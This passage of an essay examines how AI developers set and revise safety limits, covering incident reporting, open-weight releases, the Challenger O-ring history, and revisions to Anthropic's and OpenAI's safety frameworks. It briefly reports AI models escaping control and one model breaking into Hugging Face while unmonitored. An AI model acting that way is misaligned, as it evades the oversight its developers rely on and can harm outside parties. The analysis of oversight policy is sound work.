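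These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. If a company reviews its records every 90 days and then has 15 days to report, the authorities might not learn of an incident for 105 days. Cutting the reporting period to three days would shorten that delay by 12 days, while reviewing records monthly would shorten it by 60. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only because independent researchers had found them.

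SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, so an escape that hurts nobody may never trigger the reporting deadline. A company's own requirement should define a reportable incident more broadly and limit how long it can take to detect one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these limits assume that the developer still controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Once a developer publishes them, it cannot withdraw access, slow down users or fix a fault in the copies. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The July paper's exposure factor of 2 is a guess, but the permanence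 of the release is more important than the exact factor. A company can end a mistaken public release through an online service by switching the service off, but it cannot limit how long a mistaken release of weights lasts.

Restricting one company's model also has less effect once an open-weight model can do the same things. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

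Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary. In July the AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 separate cyber tasks, an earlier model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model that was four months older. In the simulated network attack it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older and had never completed the whole attack. The institute has less confidence in the network attack result because that test used fewer scenarios, and it says the tests may understate what open models can do. The gap is shorter on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American one 177 days behind. A company that needs defenders to be ready before an open model arrives should plan for the shortest plausible gap.

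### What the time is worth

The July paper's illustrative figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm a delay prevents. Limiting a model like Mythos Preview to approved users, instead of opening it to the public, avoids about $5.6 billion of expected harm a month, or $37 billion over six and a half months. An equally capable open-weight model would then add $11.3 billion a month, regardless of what the first company did. If defenders used the delay to prevent 30 percent of that, they would avoid about $41 billion of harm in the following year, more than the delay itself avoided.

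Much of this depends on how quickly people install fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that had not yet reached users, which reveal where the flaws are. Finding flaws early with a restricted model can therefore help attackers if the fixes become public long before users receive them. A browser maker that cut this wait from four weeks to two days would remove more than 90 percent of the time attackers have to use the fix as a guide.

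### The case for wider access

Restrictions also keep useful tools from defenders. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write that their security company, Hacktron, has begun testing open-weight models for its own work because export controls can remove a frontier model without warning and safeguards can block legitimate security work. They object most to hidden safeguards, because users can't tell why a model is performing worse, whereas after an outright refusal they at least know to look elsewhere. Hacktron sells security services and has an interest in unrestricted tools, but the problem is real. If restrictions push defenders towards open-weight models, those defenders will have weaker tools than the restricted model.

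The AI Security Institute points out that open weights let users keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no provider can change or shut down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* warns against restricting systems that pose little risk because of worries about frontier systems.

The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society withstand disruption. They compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

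The comparison with road safety works best for common fraud, where banks and email providers see many attempts and can adjust their defences. It is weaker for abilities that would let a small group do enormous damage, because road safety improved over decades as officials learned from crashes. Concern about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, because when a company decides who may use its strongest security model, a large bank is more likely to qualify than the volunteer who maintains a software library the bank depends on.

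The requirement can cap how many legitimate applicants the company turns away and how long approval takes, which limits the harm to them. If open models catch up in six and a half months and approval takes six weeks, defenders lose about a fifth of the time the restriction was meant to give them.

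## Revising a limit, and the pressure to loosen it

Suppose the hospital's linen cart has its sixth miss in October and comes out of service. The laundry is short of staff, so its manager proposes raising the trigger from six misses to ten. A cart that misses three times as often as the limit allows reaches six misses in 55 percent of years but ten in only 8 percent. Raising the trigger would leave the limit at 1 in 10,000, but the hospital would lose most of its chance of noticing a breach.

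Now suppose the engineer watches the recordings and finds that in four of the six cases a visitor walked up to a cart that had already stopped. The definition of a miss was wrong, and the hospital should correct it. Either change puts the cart back in the corridor, but the correction would be right even if the laundry had plenty of staff.

### Good reasons to change a limit

The most common good reason to revise a limit is better evidence of harm, which led NIOSH to adopt its stricter exchange rate for noise. Another good reason is a better measure. For example, Anthropic reworded a weapons threshold that, read literally, already covered many existing models.

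The system itself may also have changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August because the text, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited its models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol.

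New safeguards can justify a looser limit. If one miss in 50 injures someone and a soft bumper cuts that to one in 100, the hospital could allow twice as many misses for the same number of injuries. It should measure the bumper's effect before it changes the limit.

Inconvenience can also keep a limit from tightening. OSHA still has not adopted NIOSH's stricter noise rule.

Some revisions have a good reason but also make a requirement easier to meet. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It explained that rushing had lowered the quality of the tests. This is a fair concern, because a hurried test can miss a capability, but a three-day overrun is weak evidence that good tests need three more months.

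### The Challenger O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, sealed each joint between segments. The design assumed hot gas would never damage the rings, so the original limit on erosion was zero.

After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring to a depth of 1.3 millimetres. In 1982 NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, because the joint flexed at ignition and the ring might not seal. NASA then issued a waiver so that flights could continue.

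More erosion appeared in early 1984. Engineers calculated that it could reach at most 2.3 millimetres, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 2.4 millimetres cut away still held pressure. Managers approved the next flight on that basis, which moved the limit from zero to a figure derived from the damage.

In April 1985, gas burned 4.3 millimetres into a ring in a booster's nozzle joint and reached the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until engineers had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for every flight that followed.

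Officials also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion on one flight had reached a third of the ring's radius and tests showed that a ring failed only when cut as deep as its full radius. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that later investigated, rejected this. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

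The flights that returned safely were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate as high as 1 in 8. According to Feynman, NASA's managers estimated the rate at 1 in 100,000.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, recommended against launching below 12°C, the coldest booster joint temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, objected that they were inventing a launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

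The engineers' evidence looked weak because they had compared only the flights with damaged rings, including a warm one at 24°C. Including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern clear.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with boosters recovered | Flights with damage to the joint rings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18°C | 4 | 4 |
| Above 18°C | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The joint that failed the next morning was at about −2°C, 14 degrees colder than the joints on any earlier flight. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

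The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has happened. Most of the decisions went through formal reviews with calculations attached, which shows that a numerical argument gives no protection if the limit is adjusted to fit each breach. The original rule required evidence that the joint was safe, but by the night before the launch the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe.

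### Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It paired capability levels with required protections, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a commitment to pause as part of the arrangement. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It also removed cyberattacks from the policy, which version 2.2 had listed as a possible danger without setting a threshold.

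Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the second list alone. Two new documents carry much of the weight:

- A risk report, every three to six months, assesses the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision. If their case leans heavily on the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.
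- A roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding ways past its safeguards that at least matched its paid outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies, and in those cases it is not obliged to wait.

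Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected. Models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by the time such trials finished, stronger models were available. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Some of the protections it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it judged that this would defeat their purpose.

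Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions. The old levels, he says, constrained the company or at least forced it to admit a breach. In his view, Anthropic now has to make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong, and nothing in the policy can block a release. He also worries that a company no longer required to be able to pause will stop maintaining that ability.

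By July, four revisions had followed, none of which restored the old commitment. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews. Version 3.4 cut the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

However, the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that it also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready. It is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next generation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei,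 wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Mowshowitz's fear that a pause would not even be considered has therefore not come true. But outsiders have no published test for whether the work is ready to restart in January, so they cannot tell whether a restart would be justified or driven by impatience.

### OpenAI's provision for competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states in advance that OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to back that up.

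Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when OpenAI published it. The conditions are better than none, because loosening its safeguards quietly would break OpenAI's own rules. But the requirement to stay "more protective" than a rival still leaves a lot of room. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of harmful requests and the rival's stopped half, OpenAI could let through almost 50 times as many as before and still meet it. The condition on overall risk is the main restraint, and it depends on whether attackers could get the same help from the rival's model.

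That condition can also weaken in steps. If five companies in turn each loosen their safeguards enough to raise the overall risk by 5 percent, and each considers 5 percent too small to matter, the risk ends up 28 percent higher. Anterola and colleagues expect pressure of this kind wherever companies' thresholds differ or outsiders cannot check them, and they propose a common minimum that any company could exceed.

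Under OpenAI's framework, the company's internal advisory group is also supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement.

### Should developers set their own tolerable risk?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that developers who define their own tolerable risk undo a practice that older industries took decades to build. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to bear it. He proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, the figure HSE later used for the public. Although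 he had worked on the atomic bomb and lived through an arms race, he based his limits on what the public accepts in daily life.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have replaced this question with a race against China, and have borrowed terms such as "safety case" without their engineering meaning. They are mainly concerned with military use, where they think looser thresholds would weaken the country that adopted them by making its weapons and infrastructure less reliable.

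Their history is somewhat idealised, since passengers in the 1960s did not vote on the one-in-a-billion figure. Their point about who sets the limit is stronger. The British authority that set Concorde's risk budget did not sell Concorde, whereas NASA's booster managers both imposed the launch constraint and needed the launches to go ahead.

Defenders of flexible policies answer that early limits were often set in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not need them. Enforcing that threshold would have taken effort without protecting anyone. This is a good reason to move a threshold, but a much weaker reason to drop the requirement to act when a model crosses it.

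They also say one firm acting alone changes little. If a company accounts for a fifth of the total risk and halves its share, the total falls by only 10 percent, and by less if customers move to a careless rival. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

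Anthropic's record counts against this argument. When Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the same principles had informed laws in California, New York and the EU. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still holds that one company's good practices push others to match them, partly because job candidates who turn down a firm tell it why. If that is right, other companies should also follow when one weakens a commitment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company leading by example also draws its rivals into building more powerful AI faster. He doubts that mandatory risk reports would help much unless somebody outside the company decides whether they are good enough.

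### Tests for a revision

A reader who has only the old text and the new one can still ask four things.

It helps to write the rule for changing a limit before any breach, because the people writing it do not yet know whom it will inconvenience.

**Who approved the change?** Approval means more from someone who gains nothing when the limit loosens.

If a model or machine has crossed the current limit, the action that limit requires should happen before anyone discusses a new one.

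**Is the new evidence public?** Outsiders can check a reason only if they can see the data behind it.

| Revision | Rule written beforehand | Approved by | Old limit applied first | Evidence public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's 2024 rule on hidden faults | Yes, with a public proposal and comments | A regulator that does not sell aircraft | Yes | Yes, including objections and replies |
| O-ring erosion, 1981 to 1986 | No | NASA and its contractor | No, flights continued under waivers | No, and the most senior launch officials did not know of the engineers' objections |
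| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Partly | Its own board, after consulting the Trust | Only at the lower weapons threshold | Reasons yes, trial data only in summary |
| OpenAI's rewrite, announced August 2026 | Partly | Its own leadership | Yes | Partly |

Anthropic's old policy allowed it to lower safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking that exception, and the new text says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". The old limit is also hard to judge because Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold for automated AI research, before that threshold had ever required any action.

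OpenAI did better on this point. In 2025 it said it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It did not do so in time, but it applied the existing rules to Astra instead of waiting for the update.

The hospital can build the tests into the cart's requirement:

*Only the patient safety committee may change this limit, and the department that runs the cart has no vote. The committee may not loosen the limit while the cart is out of service for a breach. It must publish its evidence a month before any change takes effect.*

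The drawback of this clause is that staff will still have to push the linen by hand until the cart has passed under the old definition, even if the engineer finds that four of the six misses were visitors walking up to a parked cart.
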